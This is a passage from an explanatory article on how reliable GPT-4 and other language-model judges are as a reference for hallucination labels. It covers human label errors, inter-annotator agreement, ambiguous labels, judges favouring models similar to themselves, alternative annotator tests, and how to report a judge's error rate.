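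But the models did not correct labels reliably either. Across the four datasets, when the models contradicted a label, the reviewers sided with them only about 46% of the time. The models were right more than two thirds of the time when their averaged confidence was above 95%, so their confidence can help choose which labels to check again.

Nahum and colleagues also compared how consistently different labellers worked. These are the Fleiss's kappas on the examples where the models and the original labels disagreed:

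| Labellers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three crowd workers per example | −0.004 |
| Two experts, before discussion | 0.486 |
| GPT-4 with four different prompts | 0.571 |
| Two experts, after discussion | 0.851 |

The crowd workers, recruited online with minimal qualifications, agreed no more than they would by chance. GPT-4's kappa is slightly higher than the experts' before their discussion, but it measures GPT-4's agreement with itself across four prompts. If GPT-4 mislabels an example under one prompt, it will probably mislabel it the same way under the others, which raises its kappa. The experts' kappa compares two people who could make different mistakes.

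With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first among nine models. Part of this gain came from the method, because the reviewers checked only labels that the models had contradicted. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the models' verdict, which GPT-4 had helped to produce. Any example that both the models and the original labellers got wrong kept its wrong label, so the true error rates in the datasets are probably higher than those in the table, and GPT-4's true accuracy may be lower than 83%.

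Experts also disagree about harder material. When Bao and colleagues had specialists label the summaries in FaithBench, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.748 for separating clear hallucinations from fully consistent summaries, 0.679 when benign additions also counted as consistent, and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a separate label.

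Discussion probably improved these labels, because one person could point out an error another had missed. Bao and colleagues encouraged the annotators to keep their labels if they were confident. But agreement after discussion doesn't show that a new group of experts would choose the same labels, since the more persuasive person may have won some of the arguments.

### Answers with more than one defensible label

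Some disagreements are not mistakes, as with the "questionable" summaries in FaithBench. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when researchers force people to choose one label for such an item and treat the most common choice as the truth.

Let $\theta_H$ be the share of people who think that only "hallucinated" is defensible, and $\theta_B$ the share who think that both labels are. If people in the second group choose "hallucinated" with probability $f$ when they have to pick one, the share of people who flag the item is

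$$\theta_H + f\,\theta_B$$

This example simplifies a model that also allows for careless errors. Suppose 20% of people see only "hallucinated" as defensible, 30% see only "sound" as defensible, and 50% see both as defensible. If people in the last group tend to give the answer the benefit of the doubt and choose "hallucinated" only 30% of the time, 35% of all people will flag the item and the majority label will be "sound". Suppose a judge's repeated verdicts reflect the same split of views, but it chooses "hallucinated" 90% of the time when both labels seem defensible. It will flag the item in 65% of runs, so its majority label will be "hallucinated". A comparison of majority labels will count the judge as wrong, even though it differs from people only in how it chooses between two defensible labels.

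Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend letting people select every label they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling people when to use it. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that had the best agreement by the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguity. They did not test hallucination labels, and ambiguity should matter much less for questions with one short, indisputable answer. Judging summaries is probably more like judging toxicity, since even the FaithBench specialists needed a category for disputed cases.

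This ambiguity also affects the statistical corrections. Prediction-powered inference, for example, treats each human label in its sample as correct. If people tend to label ambiguous answers "sound", the corrected hallucination rate will reflect that tendency, however many answers they label.

### Errors that judges share with the models they score

Independence is the harder requirement for GPT-4 to meet. Companies train language models on overlapping text, so a judge may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are and whether judges favor models that make mistakes like their own (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025).

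Their measure, called CAPA, resembles Cohen's kappa. It compares two models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly. By chance, both will be right on 25% of the questions and will choose the same wrong option on 0.25/9, or about 3%, for a total of 28%. If they agree on 64%, $\kappa_p$ is (0.64 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 0.5. Choosing different wrong options counts as disagreement, so $\kappa_p$ reflects shared false beliefs and not just shared difficulty.

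Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide whether free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions were correct, relying only on their own knowledge. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects ability, since strong judges resemble strong models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

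Such a bias can distort a comparison of hallucination rates. For example, two models might each hallucinate in 10% of their answers, while the judge misses half of the first model's hallucinations but only a tenth of the second's. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the measured rates will be 5% and 9%. Choosing a judge from another company may not prevent this, because the correlation was not limited to models from the judge's own family.

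Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. But the remaining bias was mostly smaller for large judges than for small ones, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest correlation, 0.35. The study tested no OpenAI model as a judge, and its correlations do not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. It also gave the judges no reference answers, and having them would probably have made shared falsehoods less of a problem.

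A detector can pick up labelling mistakes more directly, by being trained on them. Nahum and colleagues tested nine models, including two small classifiers they had trained on other examples from the same datasets. Correcting the test labels raised the AUROC of all seven prompted language models and lowered that of both classifiers. One classifier, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second place to eighth as its AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.80. It had probably learned some of the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes, and scored higher on the uncorrected labels by repeating them. The corrections favored language models, which may explain part of the change. The probes in *HALP*, which Kogilathota and colleagues trained and tested on GPT-4's labels, may also have scored somewhat higher by repeating GPT-4's mistakes.

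Another objection is that GPT-4 cannot certify answers to questions beyond its ability. The experiments on financial questions support this for judges without a correct reference answer. People have the same limitation: Bao and colleagues removed many sports passages from FaithBench because their annotators did not know the terminology. But these annotators could recognize what they didn't understand and leave it out, while a model judge will usually give a label when asked for one.

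### The alternative annotator test

Since neither human labellers nor LLM judges are perfect, some researchers ask the more practical question of whether a judge can take the place of an additional human labeller. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this question into a statistical test. The test needs at least three people, who usually have to label 50 to 100 items each.

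1. Set one person aside. For each answer, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's. Call this proportion $\rho^{J}$. Then count how often the person's share is at least as high as the judge's, and call that $\rho^{P}$. Ties count towards both.
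3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^{J} > \rho^{P} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each person, and adjust the results for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

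The allowance of 0.2 for experts is generous. Suppose that, in 100 answers, the expert set aside matches the others better than the judge does on 15, the judge matches them better on 5, and the two tie on 80. Then $\rho^{J}$ is 0.85 and $\rho^{P}$ is 0.95. The gap of 0.10 is statistically significant, so the judge is measurably worse than this expert. But the gap is also significantly smaller than 0.2, so the judge wins the comparison. If the other two experts gave the same result, the judge would pass despite being worse than all three.

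Rare hallucinations cause a more serious problem. If only 5 of 100 answers are hallucinated and the experts label all 100 correctly, a judge that never flags anything will lose to each expert on 5 answers and tie on 95. It will pass the test, even with an allowance of 0.1.

Something close to this happened with SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores for consistency, which is close to faithfulness. The human score was 5, the maximum, in 89% of cases. Most of the judges gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed the test. Mistral 7B passed because it also gave mostly high scores, although its correlation with the human scores across all aspects of quality was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rare labels in such cases. Anyone applying the test to hallucinations will usually need that version.

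They ran the test on ten datasets with six judges, including GPT-4o but not the original GPT-4. On nine of the datasets, at least one judge passed with some prompt. No judge passed on MT-Bench, the source of GPT-4's well-known 85% agreement with people. Each expert had labelled only about 82 of its items, so a larger sample might have given a different result.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that does not need the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The judge passes if its labels increase disagreement by significantly less than 10%. In the example with five hallucinations, the judge that never flags anything would fail because it would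 lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

Newer judges passed this test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Success depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on one kind of material may fail on another.

One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, had reliably correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing indicated accuracy. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person, 8 passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people were 94% accurate on these photographs, and hallucination labels are often harder to get right.

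Neither test can establish that labels are true. Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal judge under their test always gives the same label as the human majority. If most people overlook an invented detail and the judge catches it, that answer counts against the judge. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that people and the judge share. They also recommend against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement was below 0.1. Some of the first-round labels in FaithBench would have fallen short of the 0.2 minimum.

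### Reliability and validity

In measurement, reliability means getting the same result each time, and validity means measuring the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models used as judges. It reviews how commonly cited papers justify using them, and argues that any such justification depends on assumptions that researchers have to examine for each application.

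Much of the evidence in GPT-4's favor concerns reliability. Its kappa of 0.571 across four prompts shows that its verdicts are fairly stable, but not that they are correct. Agreement among human labellers doesn't show that their labels are correct either. Labellers who are all told to ignore false details outside the main answer can agree perfectly and still undercount hallucinations.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured the two properties separately. Seven judges assessed texts before and after small edits. Some edits changed only the style, so a valid judge should have kept its verdict. Others changed the quality being judged, and human annotators had established whether it rose or fell. The judges scored 0.945 for stability under the first kind of edit, but only 0.319 for responding to the second.

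They were better at noticing that a claim had become broader than that it had become more definite. Both kinds of change can produce a hallucination. If a study found that a drug may help some patients, a summary that says it may help all patients is too broad, and one that says it does help some patients is too definite. A judge that misses the second error every time will look perfectly consistent. The experiment covered four domains and was not limited to hallucination, so its figures are not estimates of how many hallucinations a judge misses.

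### A working reference with a stated error

Researchers can use GPT-4's labels as a working reference without accepting them as the truth, as doctors do with an imperfect test, provided that they report how often the judge errs. Error rates change with the model version, prompt, definition of hallucination and kind of output, so researchers have to report them for the particular combination they used. They should also report false positives and false negatives separately, along with how often people agreed with each other.

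This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. Santilli and colleagues showed that imperfect labels can still rank detectors correctly if the errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores. Tamber and colleagues already take this position with FaithJudge by publishing counts of its mistakes against human labels.

Researchers measure the stated error against human labels, which have errors of their own. If only the human label is wrong, the disagreement counts as the judge's error, and if both labels are wrong, the error goes unnoticed. Suppose that people mislabel 10% of answers, and a judge mislabels half of those and no others. The two will disagree only on the other half, 5% of all answers, where the judge was right.

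If experts review the disagreements without knowing who gave which label, they can correct the first problem but not the second. To find shared errors, they also have to review a random sample of the answers on which people and the judge agreed, and look up the facts instead of relying on memory. Suppose people and a judge agree on 900 of 1,000 answers, and experts find 4 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 of those 900. That implies about 36 shared errors among the 900, none of which would have been counted in the judge's stated error rate.
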